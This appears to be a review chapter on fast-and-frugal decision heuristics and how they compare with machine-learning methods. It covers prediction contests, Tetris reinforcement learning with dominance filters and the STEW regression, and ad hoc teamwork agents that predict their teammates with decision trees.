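The validity order usually did better than the greedy order on new pairs. In 35 of the 63 data sets, its learning curve was above the greedy one at some sample sizes and never below it. The opposite happened in four. In two more, the greedy order started behind and overtook the validity order as examples accumulated. In the remaining 22, the curves were practically the same, as expected when a numerical cue comes first and decides nearly every comparison.

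Şimşek and Buckmann report this pattern without explaining it. The likely reason is that the greedy method has higher variance, probably because it estimates later cues from fewer examples. Suppose an agent has 40 training pairs and several independent binary cues, each of which differs in half of the pairs. Take-the-best estimates each cue's validity from about 20 pairs. The greedy method uses about 20 pairs for its first cue, 10 for its second, 5 for its third and two or three for its fourth. For a cue with a validity of 75%, the chance of getting the direction wrong is under 1% with 20 examples, but 16% with three and 25% with two.

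Şimşek and Buckmann (2017), in *On Learning Decision Heuristics*, analysed how each additional example changes the variance of a heuristic's estimates. This led them to a family of rules that includes both tallying and the lexicographic rules. Such a family would suit an agent that is still gaining experience, because the agent wouldn't have to commit at the outset to weighting cues equally or ranking them in a strict order.

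### Whether the opponents were strong enough

A heuristic's win over other methods is good evidence of its accuracy only if those methods were good and had a fair chance. In the 20-task comparison described earlier, which Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published in 1999, take-the-best got 71% of new pairs right, tallying 69% and multiple regression 68%. But regression was at a disadvantage because it had no penalty on large weights and because, as Şimşek and Buckmann point out, the researchers had split every numerical cue at its median, so regression could not use the size of the difference between two cue values. In the 63 data sets, where the cues kept their original values, regression finished slightly ahead of take-the-best.

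In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger competitors on the German cities task. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) call the heuristic's success with small learning samples on this task striking, but that result comes from a single data set.

*Estimating Quantities* (Woike, Hoffrage and Hertwig, 2012) compared methods for estimating a quantity, a different task from comparing two objects, on 99 data sets with binary cues. The best heuristic, Zig-QEst, works like a fast-and-frugal tree with a number at each exit. It starts with cues that pick out extreme cases and alternates between the low and high ends until the object reaches an exit. If the object is negative on the cue whose negative cases had the lowest average, the estimate is that average. If it is positive on the cue whose positive cases had the highest average, the estimate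 is that one.

When the methods learned from half of the cases, Zig-QEst and a neural network that blends the values of similar stored cases predicted about equally well, and better than the other methods. With three quarters of the cases, linear regression predicted best. A simpler heuristic that looked only for low values predicted badly, so simplicity alone did not make a method accurate. The network improved more than Zig-QEst with extra cases. But Woike and colleagues gave the network's one adjustable setting the same value in all 99 data sets, whereas a practitioner would have tuned it for each.

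The largest tables come from *Classification in the Wild*, a 2020 book by Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer that covers 64 classification tasks, each with 95 to 32,561 cases and 3 to 1,418 cues. *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, by Katsikopoulos and Canellas, reports that fast-and-frugal trees and tallying both misclassified 20.9% of new cases on average, compared with 20.4% for CART. CART tended to do better on easy tasks, where errors were rare, and the heuristics on hard ones. This is good evidence that a simple rule can still work on a large table. It is weaker evidence about machine learning in general, because CART is a single decision tree, one of the less accurate methods in common use.

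Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe a case in which the criterion favours a simple rule. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami observed several hundred bail hearings in two London courts and tried to predict the magistrates' decisions. On decisions that had not been used to fit them, rules with three cues were correct 89% of the time, and models that weighted and added 25 cues were correct 79% of the time. One of the successful rules opposes bail if the prosecution, a previous court or the police has already opposed it or set conditions. The magistrates may well have decided in roughly this way, in which case the simple rule would have had the right form from the start. These percentages don't measure how well the rules predict which defendants would have failed to appear.

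An anonymous reviewer of Şimşek and Buckmann's 2015 paper questioned whether the competing models were strong enough, writing that if the argument is that heuristics come close to the best models, then the best models "should really be powerful". Şimşek and Buckmann replied that pruning already adapts CART to each data set, and they ran an extra test against tuned linear support vector machines, which can't represent interactions between cues. Averaged over the 63 data sets, tallying was more accurate than the support vector machines with up to seven training pairs and less accurate after that, while take-the-best was level with them or slightly worse at most sample sizes.

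*Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) compares heuristics on 56 data sets with algorithms that include support vector machines and random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. Heuristics were on average a few percentage points behind the most accurate algorithm, and in many data sets they led over all or part of the learning curve. Katsikopoulos likewise concludes from decades of such contests that the differences in accuracy are not that large.

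Whether a gap of a few percentage points is small depends on the comparison. If the best method gets 75% of the pairs right, it beats guessing by 25 points, and a heuristic that is three points behind loses about an eighth of that advantage. This may be a worthwhile trade for a doctor working with pencil and paper. A machine that can easily run either method gains nothing from the heuristic unless looking up the cues takes substantial resources.

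The contests leave out some advantages that a competing method would have today. In the comparison studies, the learners were trained only on which object in each pair was larger, while a regression on the criterion itself would also use the size of the difference. None of the contests described here seems to include gradient-boosted trees, a standard choice for tables of data, which build many small trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

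### Networks pretrained on synthetic tables

Since these contests, researchers have changed how machines learn from small tables. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues published the second version of TabPFN in *Nature*. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The researchers trained it on millions of synthetic tables, generated from random networks of cause and effect, to predict hidden entries in one column from the rest of the table.

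After this training, the network's weights stay fixed. An engineer gives it the rows whose criterion values are known together with the new rows, and it returns its predictions in a single pass. For tables of up to 10,000 rows, Hollmann and colleagues found that it classified more accurately after 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods after four hours of tuning. Its successor, TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles tables of up to 50,000 rows. By this standard, comparisons with a single decision tree or an unpenalised regression are outdated.

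Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these networks with take-the-best or tallying. The networks would probably predict better on most tables with more than a few dozen rows, because training gives them a preference for the kinds of relation in the synthetic tables, and the rows of a new table can override that preference. They resemble the intermediate models of Parpart and colleagues, which predicted better than the heuristics, except that the networks' preference comes from training instead of a formula.

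The outcome is harder to predict below about ten rows, because developers mostly test such networks on tables with hundreds of rows or more. A network given only numbers also lacks the background knowledge that cities with a football team in the top league tend to be large, which a person setting up a tallying rule already has. In the example with five cues, that knowledge mattered more than the choice of method.

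A fair test would therefore have to separate the rule's contribution from the person's. Each method should learn from the same objects and judge the same new pairs, with numerical cues left as they are. Training samples should range from two or three objects to half of the table. The comparison methods should include a penalised regression, boosted trees and a pretrained network, all tuned without using the test pairs. The network could estimate the criterion for each object in a pair and pick the one with the larger estimate.

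The experimenters should run everything twice, once with the cue directions unknown and once with the directions given to every method. In the second condition, the pretrained network would have to train on synthetic tables in which every cue points upwards. Recoding the test cues to point upwards would not be enough, because the network would have no information that they had been recoded. Some of the tables should contain many irrelevant cues, since an agent in a new environment doesn't start with an expert's list of cues.

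Each method's accuracy and the number of cues it looks up belong in separate columns. TabPFN reads every cue of every object, while take-the-best may stop after one or two. If tallying were still more accurate on five or ten objects than a network that had the same cue directions, the less-is-more effect would have held up in its hardest test so far. If tallying were more accurate only when the network lacked those directions, its advantage would come from having been given them.

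## Simple decision rules in reinforcement learning

In the contests described so far, every method learned from cases with known criterion values. Often, an agent that has to act has no such data. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time. Nobody tells it the right action, so it has to improve its policy (its rule for choosing actions) from the rewards alone.

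### Why Tetris is the test case

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time onto a grid that is normally 20 rows high and 10 columns wide. The player turns each piece and moves it sideways before it lands. A full row disappears, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. In the version that most researchers use, each cleared row earns one point. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, put the number of possible situations at about 7 × 2²⁰⁰, so no program can learn a separate response to each. In any one situation, however, the player has at most 34 possible placements, and the median is 17.

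Most programs therefore describe each placement by a few features and choose the placement with the highest weighted sum. Until 2008 the best such program came from Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average player. He chose six features and set their weights by trial and error:

score = −4 × holes − cumulative wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

In Tetris, holes are empty cells with a full cell somewhere above them, and wells are narrow shafts between full cells. Transitions are changes between full and empty cells along a row or column, and their number measures how ragged the pile is. Landing height is the height at which the piece comes to rest. The eroded cells feature rewards placements that clear rows containing the piece's own cells.

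In Tetris, each possible placement of a piece is an object, its features are cues, and the criterion is the number of rows the player will eventually clear. Most players could judge the direction of the main cues without data, since holes, for example, are plainly bad. Dellacherie's rule is close to tallying, because five of its six weights have the same size. It cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game. In 2009 Christophe Thiery and Bruno Scherrer added two features about holes and used a search algorithm to tune the weights. Their program, BCTS, reached 35 million. Tuning explains only part of the gap, because Dellacherie's rule played under a harsher condition for ending the game.

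### Discarding placements by dominance

In *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016) asked how well an agent could play without knowing the feature weights. They used the dominance conditions for comparing two objects to discard placements.

| Placement | Holes | Landing height | Dellacherie's score for these two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 5 | −13 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | −17 |
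| R | 3 | 4 | −16 |

An agent that knows only that holes and height are both bad can discard Q, because P leaves fewer holes at the same height. It can't yet choose between P and R, because P leaves one fewer hole but lands one row higher. If it also knows that one hole matters more than one row of height, it can discard R, because P cumulatively dominates R, being one ahead after holes and level after both features. If R had landed at height 3, P would have been ahead after holes but behind after both, and the agent would have needed the actual weights.

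The cumulative filter depends on the units of measurement as well as the order of importance. If the designer measured height in half rows, P would trail R by two on height, and the filter would keep both placements. This would do no harm, but the filter would help the agent less.

According to Algorta and Şimşek, simple dominance reduced the median number of placements from 17 to 3, and cumulative dominance reduced it to 1. *Bounded Rationality for Artificial Intelligence* reports the drop from 17 to 1 as an average. If the figures are medians, cumulative dominance left only one placement in at least half of the decisions, while simple dominance left three or more in at least half.

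The study used BCTS as its standard for judging placements. If the filters' directions and order match BCTS's weights, they never discard a placement that BCTS ranks above all others, so they lose nothing by that standard but share any mistakes BCTS makes. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the study, also pointed out that the structure was clearest on boards from games by good players. This is a problem for a learning agent, which plays badly at first and so sees different boards.

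Another reviewer worried that the study showed only that sequential decisions are easy once somebody has engineered good features. The objection is fair, and the study doesn't answer it. The researchers also found simple dominance in backgammon, but there too they used features made for the game.

The filters read every feature, so they save almost nothing for an agent that already has good weights. They help an agent that has no weights yet, because even choosing randomly among three sensible placements is much better than choosing randomly among 17.

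Despite its title, *Decisions in Tetris are Often Hard* (Haile and Sibert, 2025) defines an easy decision in a way that is compatible with the definition above. It calls a decision easy if a model of skilled play rates one placement definitively above the rest, and harder the more plausible placements there are. P beats R under any weights in the stated order, but by very little if the two weights are nearly equal. Such a decision could be hard by the study's definition, yet it is easy to get right without the weights, and a wrong choice would make little difference.

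### Shrinking the weights toward each other

An agent that knows the directions still has to learn how much each feature matters. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, built a regression that starts from equal weights and departs from them as the data require. They call it STEW, for "shrinkage toward equal weights". It minimises

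(squared error on the training data) + λ × (sum of (wᵢ − wⱼ)² over all pairs of weights)

As λ grows, differences between weights are penalized more heavily, and in the limit all the features share a single weight estimated from the data. In a paired comparison, this is a form of tallying that uses the full cue values.

Ridge regression, as before, penalises the sum of squared weights, while the Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. With an infinite penalty, both set every weight to zero and predict the same value for every case. With two features, the penalties before multiplying by λ are:

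| Weights | Ridge | Lasso | STEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 0 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 and 20 | 800 | 40 | 0 |

The Lasso allows a model to rely on a single feature, and in practice it sets many weights to exactly zero. STEW penalizes such uneven weighting most strongly, but it does not penalize large weights as long as they are equal.

Equal weighting makes sense only if the features point the same way, so the user first reverses any feature whose direction is negative. Lichtenberg and Şimşek work out what this is worth in the simplest case, where the p features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled. There, equal weights have a lower expected squared error in the weights than all-zero weights by

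p × (mean of the true weights)² − (variance of the noise)

If the true weights are 3, −2, 2 and −1, their mean is 0.5 and the first term is 4 × 0.25 = 1. After the user reverses the two negative features, the weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the mean is 2 and the term is 16. Reversing features makes no difference to ridge regression or the Lasso, because their penalties ignore the signs of the weights.

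In simulations with 20 features and weights drawn uniformly between 2 and 8, STEW predicted best on small and medium samples, but ridge regression and the Lasso caught up given enough data. Its lead shrank as the weights became more spread out. With 200 features, STEW still led over much of the range when about half were useless, but the Lasso was better when 90% were. STEW can't drop a feature, so it suits a short list of features already chosen with care.

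Wrong or missing directions hurt STEW surprisingly little. It stayed ahead when a quarter of the weights were negative, and even when the weights were spread evenly around zero, so that no direction was knowable. In that last case, a version of the Lasso that forbids negative weights did much worse than the ordinary Lasso. Unlike that ban, which is a hard bias, STEW's penalty is a soft bias whose strength was chosen by cross-validation, which tests each setting on training cases held back from the fit.

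One of these simulations casts doubt on the others. The researchers drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero, and STEW beat ridge regression at every sample size. Under those conditions, ridge regression with the right penalty is the Bayesian answer and no method can have a lower expected error, so the penalty must have been wrong. The paper's breakdown of the errors supports this. On small samples ridge had almost no variance and a great deal of bias, as it would if cross-validation had made the penalty far too strong. Some of STEW's lead elsewhere may have the same cause.

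The results on real data were more modest. Lichtenberg and Şimşek compared STEW on 13 data sets with the non-negative Lasso and the elastic net, which combines the ridge and Lasso penalties. With known directions, STEW beat both on five data sets and roughly matched them on the other eight. Plain equal weights did best on the smallest samples. In one data set, on the rents of 2,053 apartments, the researchers guessed the directions themselves (hot water and recent construction should raise the rent), and equal weights beat even STEW at every sample size.

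For the averages across the 13 data sets, though, the directions came from a Lasso fitted to all the data, including the test cases. This was meant to imitate an expert's knowledge, but it also leaks information from the test cases. When the researchers estimated the directions from the training cases alone, STEW and the elastic net performed about equally well on average, so STEW's advantage on real data came from the directions.

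### STEW in Tetris

Nobody gives a Tetris program a list of correct placements, so Lichtenberg and Şimşek had theirs generate its own examples. They call the procedure M-learning. On each turn the program goes through these steps:

1. For every possible placement, it simulates seven continuations of ten moves each. It plays them with its current weights, except that it always clears rows when it can.
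2. It makes the placement with the highest average score in the simulations.
3. It stores the features of all the available placements, together with a note of which one it chose.
4. It refits its weights to the most recent examples, at most 50 of them.

For the last step, the program treats its past choices as if it had picked placement a with probability

exp(U(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(U(b)) over all available placements b)

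where U is the weighted sum of the eight BCTS features. It then looks for the weights that make the stored choices most probable, minus the STEW penalty.

On a 10 × 10 Tetris grid, the version of M-learning with STEW averaged more than 1,000 cleared rows after three turns, with only three examples to learn from. Versions with a ridge penalty, a ban on negative weights or no penalty needed considerably more examples to play as well. After 100 turns, M-learning averaged 4,800 rows and had simulated at most 238,000 moves. CBMPI, the strongest earlier reinforcement learning method for Tetris, used 8 million simulated moves in every round of learning, and it played much worse when the researchers cut its simulated moves to a similar level.

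All the versions took their feature directions from the weights of BCTS and used both dominance filters. The comparison between penalties is therefore fair, but even the version without a penalty started with knowledge from a program that already played extremely well. A person could have supplied most of the directions, though ranking eight features by importance, as the cumulative filter requires, is much harder by intuition.

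### Learning the directions first

In 2016, an ICML reviewer asked whether an agent could learn the signs of the weights, or directions, faster than it learns useful weights. Lichtenberg and Şimşek took up this question in a second paper, *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They had noticed that M-learning became much slower when the directions were not given, which surprised them because directions are easy to learn from labelled pairs. They therefore had the agent learn the directions separately, before any weights.

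The program starts with all eight directions undecided. It chooses placements by simulation as before, now with ten continuations per placement. It plays these out by adding up only the features whose direction it has settled, each with a weight of +1 or −1. After each turn it checks, for every feature, whether the chosen placement had a higher or a lower value than most of the alternatives, and adds one to the matching count. It settles a direction when the two counts differ by more than chance would easily explain. With a 5% threshold, six agreeing turns in a row would be enough.

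Once every feature has a direction, the program switches to M-learning with the STEW penalty. It sets λ to 5/k on the k-th turn of this phase. At the start it can therefore choose among only 2⁸ = 256 policies, one for each combination of signs. As λ falls, the weights can move gradually away from ±1. In the run the paper shows in detail, the switch came at turn 36.

The researchers ran each method 100 times on the 10 × 10 grid and measured its average score over 30 games at several points during each run.

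- M-learning with directions from BCTS did best, as expected.
- Among the methods without that help, iterative expansion learned fastest and soon came close to M-learning with given directions.
- The direction-learning phase on its own, which never moves beyond weights of ±1, was strong early on and then fell behind.
- M-learning without given directions was slower, with or without the STEW penalty. So was CBMPI, although it could simulate 50 times as many moves per round.

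After 400 turns a large gap still separated iterative expansion from every other method that had to find the directions itself.

The signs-only rule is a heuristic, and its early lead was a temporary less-is-more effect, since methods that also estimated weights at first played worse from the same experience. The final policy uses all eight features and gives each its own weight, so it isn't frugal during play. Starting with signs alone reduced the experience needed for learning, which in Tetris means fewer simulated moves and less computing time.

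### Where the approach breaks

The method needs features with a fixed direction, and in Tetris people supplied those features. The cells of the raw board have no fixed direction. A full cell in the third row is good if it completes the row and bad if it covers a hole, so neither +1 nor −1 is right for it. Raw inputs would also cause trouble in the direction-learning phase, which tests each feature again after every turn and ends only when all of them have a direction. A useless feature will therefore eventually receive one by chance. This hardly matters with eight well-chosen features, but with hundreds of unselected ones the program would begin its second phase with many arbitrary signs.

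A network that learns its own features doesn't obviously solve the problem. In many networks, reversing the signs of a hidden unit and its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, so nobody can know the unit's direction in advance. Lichtenberg and Şimşek suggested extending their approach to neural networks, but doubted that directions would be meaningful in convolutional networks, the kind designed for images. Hand-made features may not be the best either. In a hard variant of Tetris that deals only the S- and Z-shaped pieces, programs with large numbers of general-purpose board patterns have outplayed programs with hand-made features.

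Directions also depend on the goal. Many commercial versions of Tetris give a large bonus for clearing four rows at once, which requires a well four cells deep for the long piece to drop into. Dellacherie's rule subtracts 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points from a placement's score for such a well. An agent that had learned "wells are bad" under the one-point rule would avoid the positions needed for the bonus, and the dominance filters would discard those placements before the agent could learn their value. Algorta and Şimşek think that a weighted sum is probably the wrong kind of rule for these versions.

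The Tetris agent also sees the whole board and has an exact simulator of the game. If part of the board were hidden, the agent couldn't count the holes that a placement leaves, so it couldn't check whether one placement dominates another. Without a simulator, it would have to try placements in the game itself, which allows only one per piece. Algorta and Şimşek suggest that similar structure may exist in StarCraft, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Units on higher ground have an advantage, so moves to higher ground may dominate the others. But a move uphill may also take longer or leave a base undefended, and then neither move dominates the other.

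It is unclear whether anyone has since made these methods work with learned features or in a harder game. Lichtenberg's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, combines a simple policy representation, meant to save training data, with Simon's satisficing, meant to save effort when the agent chooses an action. Researchers still rely on the old features in Tetris. *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (2026), which aims to make training more efficient, describes the game through features that Dellacherie and Thiery designed by hand.

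## Agents that predict their teammates with fast-and-frugal trees

A Tetris program can simulate any placement exactly because the game follows fixed rules. An agent that works with others can't do this, because the outcome also depends on what its teammates decide, and it may know nothing about how they decide. Researchers call cooperation without prior coordination ad hoc teamwork. An example is a robot joining a rescue team at a disaster site.

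Most recent methods for ad hoc teamwork train neural networks on long records of play with many kinds of partner. Hasra Dodampegama and the roboticist Mohan Sridharan, now at the University of Edinburgh, have instead been building an agent that plans by reasoning logically from hand-written rules. It predicts the other agents with fast-and-frugal trees that it learns from a modest number of examples. This is probably the fullest attempt to build an agent based on ecological rationality.

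### Rules with exceptions

Dodampegama and Sridharan (2022), in *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, tested an early version in Fort Attack, a simulated game in which three guards defend a fort against three attackers. At each step an agent can do nothing, move in one of four directions, turn either way, or shoot. The game ends when one side loses all its members, an attacker reaches the fort, or the guards hold out long enough. The ad hoc agent takes the place of one guard. It can see where everyone is but can't talk to the other guards and doesn't know their strategy.

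The agent's knowledge consists of short rules. Some have no exceptions, such as the rules that an agent can't be in two places at once or shoot an opponent who is out of range. Others are defaults, which hold in all but exceptional cases. For example, attackers usually spread out as they approach the fort.

The agent uses non-monotonic logic, which handles default assumptions more easily than classical logic because new facts can cancel earlier conclusions. If the agent sees the attackers coming head-on, it can give up the belief that they are spreading out and keep its other beliefs. In a later household version, the agent assumes that books are in the library. If it doesn't find a book there, it infers that the book was never there or that somebody has moved it.

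The defaults have no probabilities. Every statement is true, false or unknown, and the agent believes only what its rules and observations require. It therefore doesn't need the complete list of outcomes and probabilities used to calculate expected utility, but it still needs a list of objects and actions and can't reason about events outside its vocabulary.

To plan, the agent puts its rules, observations and goal into a program written in Answer Set Prolog. A solver then searches for a consistent set of beliefs in which the goal is true at some later step, and the agent takes its actions from that set. Whether the plan works depends on what the other five agents do in the meantime, so the agent has to predict their actions.

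### From game records to trees

Dodampegama and Sridharan wrote two simple strategies for each side. In the first pair, the guards stay near the fort and shoot at the attackers, who spread out and approach. In the second, both sides spread out and shoot. The researchers had agents play a few games with these strategies and recorded 10,000 examples, each containing a game state and the action an agent took in it.

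Simple statistics on these examples indicated that an agent's behaviour depended mainly on the agents' poses (positions and orientations) and its own most recent action. The researchers then recoded the positions, and their final list has 39 numbers. Six describe each of the six agents: its two coordinates, its orientation, its distance and direction from the centre of the field, and its distance from the fort. The other three are the nearest attacker's distance from the fort, the number of attackers eliminated, and the previous action of the agent being predicted.

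Although the distances add no information beyond the coordinates, they help because a fast-and-frugal tree checks one attribute at a time. A tree can test whether an attacker is close to the fort with one check on distance, but would need a long series of checks on the two coordinates. As with the holes and wells in Tetris, a simple rule can work partly because a person has already built the important relations into the cues.

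A second kind of recoding helps the planner by dividing the field into regions and each region into grid cells. The agent can then describe a distant opponent by region alone, so the solver has fewer possibilities to evaluate.

To choose a type of model, the researchers compared the game's traits with the methods in the adaptive toolbox. The game changes during play, and the agent has few examples and must decide quickly. They concluded that fast-and-frugal trees and STEW, the regression method from the Tetris research, were worth trying. They chose the trees after testing both on unseen examples, but they don't report how large the difference was.

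This is a loose way of matching a method to an environment. Most problems in robotics involve change, few examples and time pressure. These traits don't describe the structures that determine whether a simple rule will be accurate, such as dominance or steeply falling weights. The researchers could have measured those structures in their 10,000 examples. They also compared only two methods, both from the literature on heuristics, so the comparison can't show whether an ordinary decision tree would have predicted better.

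An agent in Fort Attack has eight possible actions, so the researchers trained a separate tree for each action to predict whether the agent will take it. Several trees may predict yes, or none may, so a further decision tree turns their predictions into a single predicted action. The ad hoc agent keeps one set of these trees for each type of guard and attacker it has learned about.

It also checks whether a set still fits. For each set j, it can compute the share of an agent's last N actions that the set predicted correctly:

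(c₁ⱼ + c₂ⱼ + … + c_Nⱼ) ÷ N

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if set j predicted action i correctly and 0 if it did not. As long as the share stays above a threshold, the agent goes on using that set. If every known set falls below the threshold, the agent may be facing a new type of player and need a new set. The threshold is hard to choose. One of the sets was right only 60% of the time even about the type of guard it had learned from, so a threshold of 60% would often reject it when it was the correct one.

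During a game, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It predicts the next action of every other agent.
2. It simulates those actions to estimate the next state of the game.
3. It works out which parts of the field matter and picks a goal, such as shooting a particular attacker or covering an unprotected region.
4. It builds a logic program from the relevant rules and solves it to get a plan.
5. It carries out the next action in the plan and observes what the others do.

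### Results in Fort Attack

On unseen examples from the four hand-written types, the trees predicted 85% and 60% of the actions of the two guard types, and 87% and 85% of those of the two attacker types. These figures are hard to judge without a benchmark. The obvious choice would be a one-cue rule that predicts a repeat of the last action, since an agent moving north will often keep moving north, but the study doesn't include one.

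The agent then joined guards in games where both sides followed four built-in strategies it had never seen. In the hardest, some attackers shoot at the guards to draw them away from the fort while others wait for a chance to slip in. Under this strategy, teams of ordinary guards won 7% of games and teams with the ad hoc agent won 16%. Each figure comes from 100 games, so the gap is right at the edge of statistical significance. Guards also won more often with the agent under the other three strategies, and the pattern across strategies is more convincing than any single gap.

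These results compare the complete agent with an ordinary guard. They can't show how much the trees contributed, because the agent also had its rules and planner.

Dodampegama and Sridharan also compared their agent with GPL, a 2021 method that models teammates with graph neural networks. They measured shooting accuracy, the share of a guard's shots that eliminate an attacker. GPL had trained for 9.6 million steps, but their agent was clearly more accurate under three of the four strategies and about as accurate under the hardest.

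The figures for GPL come from the supplement to its own paper, so no single team tested both methods under conditions it controlled. Shooting accuracy also favors an agent that reasons with rules, because the rules keep it from shooting at attackers that are out of range. A guard that shoots only when it is sure to hit will score well even if it lets attackers past. The researchers credit the agent's accuracy to reasoning about when to shoot.

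### What the trees add in simulated football

*Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2023), a later study, evaluates the trees separately from the rest of the agent. The agent played Half Field Offense, a football simulation in which one team tries to score against a defence that includes a goalkeeper. Its teammates were programs that other research groups had entered in a 2013 robot football competition. The agent learned trees for each type of player from only 300 games, and had to infer the players' actions from changes in the state of the game. The trees' predictions were correct 66% to 86% of the time, depending on player type and team size.

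The researchers ran 1,000 games with the full agent and 1,000 with a version that had the rules and the planner but no predictions. They took the figures for two data-driven methods, PLASTIC and PPAS, from those methods' own papers.

| Share of games in which the attacking team scored | Two against two | Four against five |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and planner only | 67% | 26% |
| Rules, planner and trees | 79% | 30% |
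| PLASTIC | 80% | 20% |
| PPAS | 80% | 20% |

In the small game, the trees added 12 percentage points, which brought the agent level with the data-driven methods. In the large game, they added four. The rules alone did better there than either data-driven method, so the agent's lead came more from its rules than from its predictions. The methods are also more alike than they look, because one version of PLASTIC predicts teammates with ordinary decision trees.

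When players could see only what was in front of them, teams with the ad hoc agent scored in 71% of the small games, while the original teams, without it, scored in 76%. In the large game, the figures were 18% and 20%. Dodampegama and Sridharan attribute the gaps to noise and call them insignificant, but with 1,000 games on each side, a five-point gap would normally be statistically significant.

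The 2023 study also improved how the agent chooses among its sets of trees. Every set starts with 100 points for each player and loses points in proportion to the error in its predictions, with orientation errors counting a tenth as much as position errors. The agent uses the set with the most points. It also adjusts the parameters of its trees during play, and if no set fits over several steps, it learns a new one.

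In Fort Attack, the other players now followed a random mix of strategies. Without any selection or revision, the guards won 63% of games against hand-written strategies and 47% against the game's own. With the new method, they won 73% and 55%. A cruder method, which deducted the same number of points for every wrong prediction, won 68% and 45%, so it was no better than using no selection or revision against the game's own strategies. With only 150 games per version, differences of up to about 11 points can easily arise by chance, and the new method's gains of 10 and 8 points fall within that range.

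A single communication rule had a larger effect in one condition. The researchers added a forest where attackers could hide from every guard except the ad hoc agent, and let the agent warn a teammate if a hidden attacker was within that teammate's range. With one of the hand-written strategies, the warnings raised the share of games won from 58% to 73%. With the game's own strategies, they made little difference and in one case seemed to do harm, as wins fell from 85% to 79%.

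### The household assistant

*Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2025) moved the agent into VirtualHome, a 3D simulation of a household. The agent and a simulated human share tasks, such as making breakfast or setting up a workstation, without communicating. The tasks arrive one at a time. Even with one agent and one human, the household has about 10²⁵ possible states.

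The agent learned its trees from 1,000 traces, which are records of what the other agents did in particular states. The trees' attributes were the teammate's last two actions, its position and orientation, the objects in everyone's hands, the objects needed for the goal, the current and previous tasks, and a few facts about the day, such as whether guests were coming. The researchers built the trees to avoid false positives, in which a tree predicts an action that the teammate doesn't take.

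The agent also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to guess the next task so that it could prepare. A program then checked the guess against earlier days. The researchers ran 100 daily routines with different parts of the agent switched off. The full agent's team needed 26.8 steps and 361 seconds on average. The table gives the other versions' results as multiples of the full agent's.

| Version of the agent | Steps | Time |
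|---|---|---|
| Predicts the teammate and guesses the next task | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Guesses the next task only | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Predicts the teammate only | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Does neither | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini chooses every action | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Without the trees, the agent's team took about a tenth longer. In one routine, an agent without predictions went for the same cupcake, candy bar and cutlets as the human at the same moments, and the team took 34 steps. With predictions, the agent fetched other things and the team took 28 steps. Predicting the next task helped more, because the agent could collect things for two tasks on one trip.

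In *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2026) describe the complete household agent and report that the trees predicted 85% of the simulated human's actions. Because the agent looks several steps ahead, errors add up. If each prediction is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, three in a row are all right only 61% of the time. The agent therefore needs to replan when a teammate does something unexpected, and the logical planner lets it do so.

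The human in these studies was simulated by a program written in the same logical language that the agent uses for planning. It had its own preferences, such as coffee or tea, and some of its actions failed at random. Dodampegama and Sridharan explain that they could not have run enough trials with real people to reach statistically significant conclusions. That is reasonable, but a program that plans with fixed rules is probably easier to predict than a person who gets distracted or changes their mind, so the 85% figure can't be assumed to hold in a real kitchen.

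The last row of the table is weak evidence of what language models can do now. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model when OpenAI released it in 2024, and current models are far stronger. It broke rules stated in its instructions, for example by moving to a place not next to its current one, even though the researchers corrected its errors up to three times per trial.

The 2026 study also compared GPT-4o mini's guesses about coming tasks with those of a simple statistical model that used only data from past days. Precision, the share of guessed tasks that were correct, was 78% for the language model and 75% for the simple one. Recall, the share of correct tasks that each model guessed, was 76% for both. The program that checked the language model's guesses raised their precision to 99%. The study doesn't report the same check on the simple model's guesses, so it doesn't show whether the agent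 needed a language model for this job.

### Resolving ambiguous requests

Sridharan's group has also built an assistant that uses heuristics in a different way. Fu and Sridharan gave it requests that could refer to several objects, such as "place a fruit on the table" in a kitchen with apples, oranges and bananas. It doesn't use fast-and-frugal trees. It first uses logical rules to discard objects that can't be meant, and then scores the rest on three cues:

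- how closely the object's name is related in meaning to the situation created by the previous request
- how often and how recently the object came up in the current session
- how well the object matches this user's habits

Suppose the user has just had the assistant put a book on the table, and now says "Could you switch on…" without finishing the sentence. The lamp, the television and the microwave can all be switched on. The weights of the three cues are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. The lamp scores 0.475 on meaning, because it goes with reading, 0 on recent use and 0.50 on habit, because this user often turns on a light after handling something printed. Its total is

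0.40 × 0.475 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.42

against 0.24 for the television and 0.19 for the microwave. The assistant acts if the best score is at least 25% higher than the next, and otherwise asks the user. Here the lamp leads by 75%, so it turns on the lamp.

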